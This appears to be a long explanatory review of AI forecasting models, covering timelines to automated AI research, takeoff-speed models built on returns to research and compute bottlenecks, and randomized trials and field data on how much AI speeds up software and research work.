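AI Futures Project's replacement model, released in December 2025, has 33 parameters. It starts from METR's time-horizon trend and a guess about the horizon an automated coder would need. It then adjusts the trend for changes in computing power and research staff, for AI's help with research, and for whether each doubling of the horizon gets easier or harder. Once the automated coder arrives, the model tracks improvements in research taste, which determine the speed of takeoff. The project says that data support only some of the inputs and that the rest are "intuitive guesses".

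With central inputs and superexponential growth, the old model put the superhuman coder in January 2027 and the new one puts it in December 2031. The project traces the five-year difference to four changes:

| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before the milestone | 2 years |
| The leading company's computing power and staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
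| Experiments need computing power as well as researchers | 1 year |
| New values for other inputs, mostly about time horizons | 1 year |

The first change fixed another mistake as well as the bug. The old model had assumed that doubling the speed of research would double the pace of software progress indefinitely, even though improvements get harder to find. About half of the last delay came from slower growth than expected in the 80 percent horizon. The rest of that delay and the other three did not depend on AI progressing more slowly than expected.

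The new model still relies on an assumption about how much easier each doubling gets. METR (2026), in a note on the limits of its time horizons, warns that the model is very sensitive to this number and that there is little data on it. As a rough illustration using only the horizon trend, going from Claude Opus 4.5's 27-minute horizon in late 2025 to 100 years of work takes about 19 doublings. If each doubling takes 5.5 months, AI reaches the 100-year horizon in mid-2034. If the first takes 5.5 months and each later one takes 8 percent less time than the one before, which is close to the model's central value, AI reaches it in mid-2030.

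Daniel Kokotajlo found a similar difference in the full model, where assuming exponential growth delayed his date for the automated coder by five years, to 2034. Using the faster doubling time of about four months seen since 2024 moved the date up to 2030, even with exponential growth. He was also unsure how long a horizon to require, and asked whether a month would be enough or whether it would need to be 100 years.

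The dates the forecasters publish as their own views differ from the model's output. With Lifland's inputs, the model gave a median of late 2030 for the automated coder. He then used his own judgement to move the date about a year and a half later, to mid-2032, because the model might contain unknown mistakes and AI companies might run short of training data.

### Kwa's eight-parameter model

Thomas Kwa, the lead author of METR's time-horizon paper, built a much smaller model to see whether the complexity was necessary. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) has eight parameters and doesn't use time horizons at all. Its output is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, written f. Kwa assumes that AI does those tasks so quickly that people only ever wait for the rest, on which all the human researchers now work. If AI automates 90 percent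 of tasks, the staff concentrate on the remaining tenth and get ten times as much labour on each task. His equation for research is

research output = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ

where L is human labour, C is computing power, and α and ζ set how much each contributes. Kwa's ranges put α at roughly 0.2. Automating 99 percent of tasks would multiply the labour on each remaining task by 100, but would raise research output only about 2.6-fold if computing power stayed the same. Research output then improves software, with each improvement harder to find than the last.

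The automated share of tasks rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. Kwa assumes that in January 2026 AI could do between 25 and 50 percent of tasks, software was becoming five times as efficient each year, and computing power was growing 2.6-fold a year. Effective compute was therefore growing 13-fold a year. He guesses that going from 50 to 73 percent automation would take between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute.

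On this curve, a given multiple of effective compute always multiplies the odds of automation by the same amount. A share of 37.5 percent is odds of 0.6, and a share of 99 percent is odds of 99, which is 165 times higher. If the growth rates of January 2026 continued, these would be the dates:

| Effective compute needed to go from 50 to 73 percent | Yearly growth in the odds | Date of 99 percent automation |
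|---|---|---|
| 4.5 times as much | 5.5-fold | Start of 2029 |
| 17 times as much | 2.5-fold | Autumn 2031 |
| 67 times as much | 1.8-fold | Spring 2034 |

The full model's median is a little later than the one in the middle row, because in that model software improves more slowly over time and growth in computing power drops after 2029. Kwa gives the median as late 2032 in one place and mid-2032 in another, and he doesn't put much weight on the exact date. He spent about 15 hours on the project and describes the inputs as educated guesses, taken partly from other models and partly from asking around.

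Kwa concludes that the AI Futures Model's results are "fairly robust to simplifications", and that any reasonable model will put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. The first conclusion is sound, since his model has a quarter of the parameters and gives a similar date. But Kwa adapted his model from the AI Futures Model and chose the inputs knowing its results, so the agreement is weak evidence that the date is right. The models also have different targets, since AI never automates the last fraction of the work in Kwa's model, while the AI Futures Model's automated coder replaces a company's whole coding staff.

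The second conclusion depends heavily on growth in computing power, which Kwa assumes. A commenter who reran the model with no software progress still got 99 percent automation by 2045. If automation follows this S-curve and companies keep buying chips, the model will eventually reach 99 percent whatever happens in research. The S-curve, which Kwa chose for its simplicity, is therefore the first assumption to check if the forecast seems doubtful. If the last tenth of research tasks were much harder to automate than the curve implies, the date could be far later. Kwa acknowledges that his own view is more uncertain than the model's output.

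Within months, there was new evidence on one of Kwa's inputs, the uplift from AI. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before they used AI. In July 2026 Kwa argued, in a note listed by METR, that this implied an uplift above 2 for individual researchers, though he cautions that others at METR disagree with his assumptions. If he is right, the uplift is just above the range of 1.33 to 2 that he had assumed for January. AI would still not be much ahead of his forecast, because the middle row of the table already implies an uplift of about 1.9 by July.

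### What to check in a model

Running a model shows what a set of assumptions implies, which is hard to work out in one's head. It also shows which assumptions a disagreement depends on. For example, two people who disagree about the AI Futures Model's date can find out whether they disagree about chips or about time horizons. Running a model produces no new observations, so it can't supply the value of an input that nobody has measured. It also can't account for a cause the model's builders left out, such as a government ordering companies to pause.

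The most obvious check on a model is whether it fits past data, though a bad fit is more informative than a good one. METR's original trend had only 11 data points, and a model with six or more adjustable parameters can fit 11 points in many ways. A harder test is to predict later data from earlier data, as Roodman did for world output. Kwa thinks this isn't feasible for his model because AI automated little research before 2025. His model will become easier to test as companies and researchers measure uplift repeatedly.

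A sensitivity analysis changes a model's inputs to see how far the forecast date moves. It is only informative if it includes values that could change the answer. The AI 2027 write-up assumed that RE-Bench scores would level off at 2.0 and reported that any limit from 1.75 to 2.25 made little difference. But all of those limits are above the model's target score of 1.5. With a limit of 1.4, AI would never have reached the target. Changing one input at a time can also hide late dates. In Kwa's analysis, steeply diminishing returns to research alone give a median of 2034, and the date moves past 2036 only if automation is also slow.

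Published code lets outsiders find mistakes that the builders missed. For example, titotal could not have discovered the unused RE-Bench curve from the write-up alone. Published code also lets readers enter their own numbers, which is useful when the builders' numbers are guesses.

Modelers should label guessed inputs and say who made each guess and why. It helps to guess before seeing the effect on the forecast date, because it's tempting to adjust an input until the answer looks sensible. Lifland tried this for the AI Futures Model by comparing how hard it would be for AI to move between tasks of different lengths, without knowing what his answers implied for the curve. His comparison of hours with weeks implied that each doubling of task length is about 7 percent easier than the last, and his comparison of weeks with years implied 30 percent. The model uses 8 percent throughout, partly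 because 30 percent fitted past data badly and seemed too aggressive compared with other trends.

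## Models of how fast AI progress would accelerate

Timelines models estimate when AI will take over AI research. Takeoff models start at about that point and estimate how fast progress would be afterward. Progress could speed up as better AI does better research, or slow down as the remaining improvements become harder to find. Most takeoff models focus on software, because a company can change its algorithms much faster than anyone can build a chip factory.

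### The feedback condition

Let A be software efficiency, meaning how much a company can get out of a given amount of computing power, and let I be the research input. Economists often use an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe technology in general:

growth rate of A = constant × I^a / A^b

The exponent a measures how much a larger research effort speeds up progress at any one time. It is below 1 if researchers get in each other's way or duplicate work. The exponent b measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If the number of researchers stays the same, A^b keeps rising and growth slows.

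Now suppose AI does all the research. Doubling software efficiency lets the company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so I rises in proportion to A. Replacing I with A gives

growth rate of A = constant × A^(a − b)

Forecasters usually express the result in terms of the returns to research, r = a/b. Growth speeds up when r is above 1, slows down when r is below 1 and stays exponential when r is exactly 1.

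Each doubling of A takes 2^(b − a) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that b is 1 and that the first doubling takes a month.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.87 times as long | 9 days | 5.8 months |
| 1 | The same | 1 month | 10 months |
| 0.7 | 1.23 times as long | 6.5 months | 30 months |

In the top row, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than eight months, so the equation must fail at some point as software approaches its limits. In the bottom row, where r is 0.7, ten doublings take two and a half years because the first is so quick. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times more efficient, which would take more than six years at the recent pace of roughly a threefold gain each year. A value of r below 1 rules out self-reinforcing acceleration but still allows a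 burst of very fast progress when AI first takes over.

The value of b also matters. *GATE* (2025), the Epoch AI model, sets a to 0.4 and b to 0.32, so r is 1.25. This r is higher than the one in the top row, but each doubling takes only about 5 percent less time than the last.

Better software may make AI researchers more capable as well as more numerous. The January 2026 post *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff* therefore weights AI labour by its capability. If a 1 percent gain in efficiency raises research input by q percent, progress speeds up when r × q > 1. The derivation above assumed that q was 1, but it could be higher if capability matters a lot, or lower if people or chips limit the research.

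### Estimates of the returns to research

When research input and efficiency have both grown at steady rates for a long time, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of input. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues used a similar method in 2020 to argue that ideas are getting harder to find. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) report in *Estimating Idea Production* that American productivity grew by 1.41 percent a year from 1948 to 2014 while research input grew by 5.15 percent. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 0.27, close to the Bloom team's estimate of about 0.32. At 0.32, research input has to double about three times for productivity to double once.

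If AI software had returns that low, full automation of research would produce a burst of progress that soon faded. But productivity across a whole economy is a poor proxy for the efficiency of AI software, and the estimate is also uncertain. Productivity and research input rose so closely together that, for estimating a and b separately, 67 years of data carry only about as much information as three independent observations. When Erdil and colleagues refitted the equation, they couldn't rule out that this measure of research had no effect on productivity. The low value of r is reliable only if we already assume that the research caused the growth.

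They also estimated r for several kinds of software:

| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 (best estimate) |
| Computer vision | 0.82 to 2.42 (90% interval) |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.46 to 3.67 (90% interval) |
| Linear programming | 0.25 to 3.10 (90% interval) |
| SAT solvers, which test whether logical formulas can be true | 1.28 to 6.90 (90% interval) |

The chess estimate has the best data, with 255 measurements of the efficiency of the Stockfish program between 2013 and 2024. It measures research input by the number of tests run each day on the project's shared testing platform. That is closer to counting experiments than researchers, so it's unclear how the estimate applies to a company that suddenly gains a million AI researchers but no additional chips. Stockfish's progress also included a sudden jump in 2020, when its developers added a neural network.

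Three of the four intervals in the table include 1, so the data don't settle whether AI research would speed up or slow down in those fields. More careful statistics won't help much, because the hardest problem is deciding what counts as research input. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates that each year staff at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold, the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold, and algorithms became about three times as efficient. If staff doubled each year, counting only staff gives an r of about 1.6, while giving chips two thirds of the weight and staff one third gives 1.07. With the same weights, r falls to 0.95 if staff tripled. Whether progress would feed itself or fizzle out could therefore depend on a headcount that outsiders can only estimate.

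The choice of input measure affects estimates of r more when the record is short. A new field starts with few researchers, so the number working on its best systems can grow much faster than the number in the wider field. Both are reasonable measures of input, but the narrower one gives a lower r. The two growth rates might converge over several decades, but modern language models haven't existed for that long.

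### Forethought's simulations

Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden put these uncertainties into a simulation in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). The simulation begins when AI can fully automate AI research, and it holds computing power fixed. They draw r from a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and the initial speed-up from a range of 2 to 32 times the recent pace, with a median of 8. They draw the distance to the limits of software efficiency from a range of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, or about 20 to 53 doublings.

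They estimate a roughly 60 percent chance that the loop would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten years into the same period. This is an intermediate view, in which a large acceleration is likely but an extreme one is unlikely.

These probabilities mostly reflect the chosen ranges. The simulation draws r evenly on a logarithmic scale, which puts about 58 percent of the draws above 1 before any modelling. With a range of 0.3 to 2.7, which the table above could also support, the figure would be 45 percent. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge in a forum post of the same title that their results are "significantly influenced by guesswork and subjective judgement". The simulation is still useful for showing that the initial speed-up and the distance to the limits matter as well as r. For example, an r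 of 1.2 can't produce ten years of progress if software is close to its limits.

### The computing bottleneck

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. If software efficiency rises a thousandfold while a company's number of chips stays the same, far more researchers have to share those chips. Whether that stops progress depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. More researchers could design experiments more carefully, or learn more from small ones, but some ideas may only be testable at large scale.

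Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. When σ is near zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like cars and drivers. When σ is above 1, plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. This table shows how much research effort increases when research labour rises and computing power stays fixed, assuming the two start out equally important.

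| σ | Labour doubles | Labour rises tenfold | Labour rises a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.08 times | 1.08 times | 1.08 times |
| 0.5 | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 1.4 times | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| 2.58 | 1.5 times | 4.6 times | 330 times |

If σ is 0.5, even an infinite number of AI researchers would only double the research effort. The feedback loop then fades, however high the returns to research are, unless ideas get easier to find over time. If σ is above 1, the loop eventually works almost as if chips weren't needed, and the condition is again that r exceeds 1. If σ is exactly 1, r has to exceed 1 divided by labour's share of the research, so a labour share of one third requires an r above 3.

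Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries over this period. If companies use over 1 percent more computing power per employee when that relative price falls by 1 percent, σ is above 1. The estimate was 2.58, which suggests that researchers can substitute for computing power quite easily.

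They then measured computing power by the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, instead of by the number of calculations. Those models grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive relative to salaries, even though each calculation became cheaper. The estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

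The two estimates come from the same 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, so the choice of measure determines the answer. Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which one is right. They had no figures for research computing at each company, so they assumed that it was always a third as large as training computing, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later Epoch estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. Getting the ratio of research to training computing wrong by the same factor every year would not affect the estimates of σ, but a ratio that changed over time could make them badly wrong. The second estimate is more vulnerable to this problem, because a fixed ratio means that the number of large experiments never changes.

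*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) takes the middle case, in which σ is 1 and computing power supplies about two thirds of the research input. The effective returns to AI labour are then only about a third as high, which puts them below 1. This is a reasonable guess if neither extreme is right. However, the answer depends on computing power's share more in this case than in the others, and nobody outside the AI companies knows that share well.

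Training is a separate bottleneck, because some improvements to algorithms help large models much more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Gundlach and others, who estimate that progress in the first stage of training is 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If a company's training runs stopped growing, some of the improvements AI researchers found might have little effect. But researchers may have found methods that suit large models because companies kept building larger ones. With a fixed supply of chips, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that work well at the current size.

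### Davidson's 2023 model

Forethought's simulation keeps the number of chips fixed, but in practice companies would keep buying them. Davidson's earlier takeoff model, from 2023, includes growth in spending as well as better chips and software. It divides cognitive work into tasks and assumes that AI can automate more of them as developers train it with more effective compute. In the model, automation raises economic output, speeds up research on chips and software, and gives investors a reason to spend more on AI.

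Davidson put the time from 20 percent automation to full automation at roughly three years. That time depends on how much more effective compute the last tasks need and how quickly effective compute grows. If full automation needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20 percent automation, and effective compute grows tenfold a year, takeoff lasts four years. If AI's contribution raises that growth to twentyfold a year, takeoff lasts about three.

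In this model a fast takeoff doesn't require r to be above 1, because more chips and money can keep growth high even if the software feedback loop would fade on its own. Showing that software can't explode by itself therefore doesn't refute a three-year takeoff. The model's weak point is the size of the gap, because nobody has observed how much more effective compute it takes to automate the hardest tasks. Doubling the gap on a logarithmic scale, from a factor of 10,000 to a factor of 100 million, doubles the takeoff time at a given growth rate.

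Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) treat software, chip technology and chip production as separate feedback loops in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, a later research note that they describe as rough. Separating the loops helps with forecasting speed because software can improve without new factories, while producing more chips usually requires them.

### Whether the loop sustains itself now

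*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a more recent paper by nine economists, examines whether today's feedback is strong enough for AI capabilities to keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. It can happen before AI has automated all research, and it might not happen even afterwards if the returns are too low.

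They break the loop into three links and measure capability with Epoch's ECI:

1. More research effort improves software efficiency. They estimate that both have recently grown about threefold a year, which makes r about 1.
2. Better software raises capability. Across past models, a 1 percent increase in effective compute went with an increase of about 0.065 ECI points.
3. Higher capability raises research effort. They have almost no direct evidence on this.

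When r is 1, the loop sustains itself only if a 1 percent gain in efficiency raises research effort by 1 percent. That efficiency gain is worth 0.065 ECI points, so each full point must raise research effort by about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues then estimate the actual figure. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI made engineers more productive at all. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold uplift, or about 9 percent per point, compounded over the 16 points. To meet the threshold, the uplift would have had to be more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though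 it appears to be strengthening.

The 9 percent is probably too high as an average, because staff tend to overstate their own productivity and engineering is only part of research. If the true uplift were twofold, the gain would be about 4 percent per point. But the gain per point may have risen recently, which an average would not show. If the whole fourfold uplift had come from the last eight points, each would have added 19 percent, which is above the threshold. The calculation is therefore decent evidence that the loop was not self-sustaining over the whole period from early 2025, but much weaker evidence about the latest models.

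The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list a newer estimate that software efficiency is growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. With the same growth in research effort, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, below their estimate of the actual gain. But the tenfold figure fits badly with their second link. Combined with four- to fivefold annual growth in training compute, it implies that the ECI should rise by about 25 points a year, while the threefold figure implies 16 to 18. Epoch has measured about 14. The 15 percent threshold is therefore more believable than the 7 percent one, although there is little public data on training compute since 2024.

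In a METR note with the same title as the paper, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), two members of the group, call the calibration "very loose" and describe it as a first draft. They consider the effect of capability on algorithmic progress the most uncertain link, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Even a loop below the threshold can speed up progress considerably, so their conclusion is compatible with METR's later estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled.

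### Bursts and narrow progress

Feedback that is strong enough today could weaken later. Suppose training has two necessary steps that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step a million times more efficient would nearly halve the total computing power needed, and further improvements to it would save almost nothing. Efficiency would grow quickly for a while and then stall until AI learned to improve the other step. Cunningham and colleagues expect such growth spurts because AI is better at some parts of model development than others.

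Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare improvements to apples on a tree, where agents quickly pick the low ones. They expect agents to do well at adjusting prompts and the software around a model, where trying an idea is cheap, and to find the first stage of training harder, because testing whether a change works at large scale is slow and expensive. METR found a similar pattern when it had agents speed up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while human work kept producing gains at about $2,500 for each 1 percent. The comparison uses a single agent run on one small problem, but it is a reason not to assume that ten times as many agents will find ten times as many improvements.

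The loop could also run without affecting much outside AI research. It needs AI to be good at finding better algorithms, and it is fairly easy to check automatically whether an algorithm is better. If these algorithms did little for skills that depend on scarce data or slow feedback, progress on benchmarks could accelerate while AI's usefulness in ordinary jobs grew at the same rate as before. Forecasters who predict a fast takeoff should therefore specify which capabilities they mean.

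### Data that would narrow the estimates

To estimate r, researchers most need better measures of research input. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how much they spend on researchers, experiments and running AI agents for research, and how each has changed over time. They found no public data on spending on agents, which may now matter a lot. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If software progress didn't speed up to match the extra input, the returns would be lower than the older data imply. Companies would also need to publish the training compute of recent models, so that outsiders could separate the effects of better algorithms from those of bigger training runs.

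To test the computing bottleneck, a company could randomly assign its teams different amounts of computing power and labour and compare their results. Ho and Whitfill propose experiments with randomized computing budgets, though these would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper alternative: asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. But in the substitution table above, doubling labour raises research effort 1.3-fold if σ is 0.5 and 1.5-fold if σ is 2.58, a difference few managers could judge. Increasing labour tenfold raises research effort 1.8-fold and 4.6-fold respectively, and companies could test this larger change by using AI agents as the extra labour.

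The feedback condition depends on how much more a better model adds to research effort than a slightly worse one, whereas most studies of uplift compare people working with AI and without it. A company could measure this difference by randomly assigning older and newer models to its researchers. At the threshold, research effort would differ by only 15 percent between models one ECI point apart, which is hard to detect in a small trial, but it would differ threefold between models eight points apart.

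Measuring the same algorithmic improvements at several sizes of training run would show how much they depend on scale. If most of the gains also appear in small runs, a shortage of training chips would slow the feedback loop less. Academic groups could make some of these measurements without access to a company's data, although they couldn't afford to test the largest sizes.

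## Experiments and field data on how much AI speeds up work

Takeoff models depend on estimates of how much AI adds to research effort. The most direct way to measure this is a randomized trial, which randomly selects the tasks people do with AI so that the results don't simply reflect people using AI on easier tasks. Early trials often used artificial tasks. In one, developers finished a basic web server 56 percent faster with AI, but few programmers build basic web servers as their job, and the AI's training data probably included many similar programs.

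### METR's randomized trial

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) paid 16 programmers $150 an hour to do 246 real jobs, such as fixing bugs and adding features, in large open-source projects that the programmers had worked on for five years on average. The programmers first predicted how long each job would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on that job. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

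The programmers took 19 percent longer to finish jobs when they could use AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent longer), although they had predicted that it would cut their time by 24 percent. After reading a description of the trial, economists predicted a cut of 39 percent and machine-learning experts predicted 38 percent.

Screen recordings show that with AI, the programmers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions. They also knew their projects very well, which left less for AI to contribute. Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, but the trial was too small to test them separately.

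After the trial, the programmers still believed that AI had cut their time by 20 percent. They had predicted fairly accurately which jobs would take longest, so their mistake was specifically about AI. It made them overestimate their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing every self-reported gain by 1.5, including the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, would be wrong because people may misjudge newer tools by more or less. But the trial shows that experienced users can be wrong even about whether AI speeds up their work.

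The 19 percent slowdown was measured with early-2025 tools and doesn't describe today's. Since then, the longest time horizon in METR's tests has grown from under two hours to about a working week. When they reported the slowdown, Becker and colleagues also warned that AI might speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

### The follow-up trial

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, AI cut task time by an estimated 18 percent, with an interval from 38 percent less time to 9 percent more. For the 47 new recruits, AI cut it by an estimated 4 percent, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Both intervals include zero effect.

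METR's *Progress Report* (2026) nevertheless says the data suggest "material acceleration", mainly because of the developers and tasks the trial missed. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One participant avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

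*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside reanalysis, estimated that AI cut time by 6 percent overall and by 12 percent on tasks where developers had expected a large benefit. The overall reduction could be much larger with the missing tasks included. If those tasks were a third of all the work and AI would have halved the time they took, then with a 6 percent cut on the rest, AI would have reduced total time by 21 percent. If AI would have cut the time for the missing tasks by 90 percent, as in the 20-hour example, the total reduction would be 34 percent, making developers about 1.5 times as fast. That is much more than the trial measured, but less than the two- to fourfold gains that people report in surveys. The calculation leaves out the developers who refused to take part, who may benefit most.

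Agents also make time harder to measure, because a developer can start an agent on one task and work on another while it runs. METR is considering shorter trials with better pay, fixed tasks, and trials in which each developer uses AI for all tasks or none. The all-or-none design would stop people choosing which tasks to submit, but even fewer would agree to take part. Comparing older and newer models would avoid much of the problem, since nobody would have to work without AI, and would also help takeoff modellers.

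### From faster coding to faster projects

Even a perfect trial of coding wouldn't measure how much faster a whole project goes. Suppose coding takes 40 percent of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster. Coding now takes 4 percent of the original time and everything else still takes 60 percent, so the project takes 64 percent as long and goes about 1.6 times as fast. In general, if AI makes a share s of the work g times faster,

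speed of the whole project = 1 / (1 − s + s/g)

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Project speed if that work is ten times faster | Project speed if that work is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.6 times | 1.7 times |
| 60% | 2.2 times | 2.5 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 20 times |

Once AI does a task ten times faster, speeding up that task further saves little time until AI can also help with more of the project. The share of research that AI speeds up therefore matters more for forecasting than record speeds on one part of it.

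The formula assumes that people work on the same projects as before. When code takes less time to write, they may write more of it, and how much they gain then depends on the value of the extra code.

### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double engineering productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests (sets of code changes that a project has accepted). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. It compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same.

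Output rose by about 12 percent when developers started using AI and kept rising as they used it more. The company approached its target in the tenth month. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain, and pull requests grew larger, so the gain didn't come just from developers working more or splitting up their changes. However, with stricter controls for company-wide changes in each month, the gain was about 1.5-fold. Developers also chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so its exact effect is uncertain.

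A short trial could miss gains like the ones at this company, which built up over months. Becker and colleagues saw no clear improvement during developers' first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor. Some of the company's gains may have come from better models, because Anthropic released three major ones during the study and He and colleagues couldn't separate their effects.

The extra code had to go through review, and the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. Automated tools soon reviewed more of the code than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later undid stayed flat, so there was no obvious fall in quality. But the study doesn't show whether customers got twice as much useful software.

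### From lines of code to finished software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work into later stages in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The table gives their estimates for developers who had adopted autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

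| Measure of output | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

With AI, these developers' output rose 30 percent measured in releases and far more measured in lines of code. Releases are an imperfect measure too, because a release with twice as many new features still counts as one.

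Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to human bottlenecks, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and the human effort needed at the next. If the two have equal weight, even an unlimited supply of code would raise output at the next stage by only 26 percent.

Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four. The new apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them.

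AI companies don't release most of their research code, so some of these bottlenecks may not affect them. But research has its own bottlenecks, such as waiting for experiments to finish and deciding what the results mean.

### Agents on open research questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents can do the other parts of research. They gave agents the central questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing power for each question, and the researchers who wrote the papers graded the results.

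The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question. This is direct evidence that today's agents can automate a large part of a project without being able to finish it. Two questions are too few to estimate reliably how often they would fail. The graders had already settled on their own answers, which may have made them harder to impress with a different approach.

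### Working backwards from merged code

Kwa based his estimate of researcher uplift on an eightfold rise in Anthropic's merged code per day between 2021–2024 and the second quarter of 2026. The company's contributors must have been writing more code for each unit of other work, because doing the same kind of projects faster couldn't explain the whole rise. If coding used to take half their time and each project still needed the same amount of code, even instant coding would only have doubled the number of projects and the amount of code.

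Kwa's simplest model of a researcher's total output is

research output = (amount of code)^β × (amount of other work)^(1 − β)

where β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If β is one half and other work stays the same, eight times as much code raises output by √8, or about 2.8 times.

Kwa then varied the elasticity of substitution between code and other work and found that it hardly changes the answer.

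| Elasticity | How much faster coding must be | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher's total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.6 times |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.8 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 times |

When extra code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend less time coding. For them to produce eight times as much code, coding must have become extremely fast, which frees a lot of time for everything else. When code is a good substitute, researchers spend more time on it, so a smaller speed-up is enough to produce the same increase. The two effects nearly cancel when code output has grown about eightfold.

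The answer depends on β, which Kwa set at one half because that was roughly the median among people he asked. If researchers had spent a third of their time coding, the gain would be exactly 2.

A bigger problem is that a line of code may be worth less than it used to be. In METR's first trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a job when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code now uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same work, useful code has grown 4.4-fold. Kwa's more cautious model, in which AI speeds up important code less than unimportant code, then gives a gain of 1.8 to 2.1. Researchers may also write code they barely need because it takes little effort or is fun.

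Kwa replies that merged code per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 8 times by spring 2026, when AI was already writing most of it. Greater wordiness probably can't explain most of that later rise. The reply is less convincing about usefulness, because the code people add may become less valuable as code gets easier to produce. On GitHub, lines of code rose 17-fold while commits rose less than threefold. If Anthropic's useful code has only tripled, Kwa's simplest model gives a gain of 1.7.

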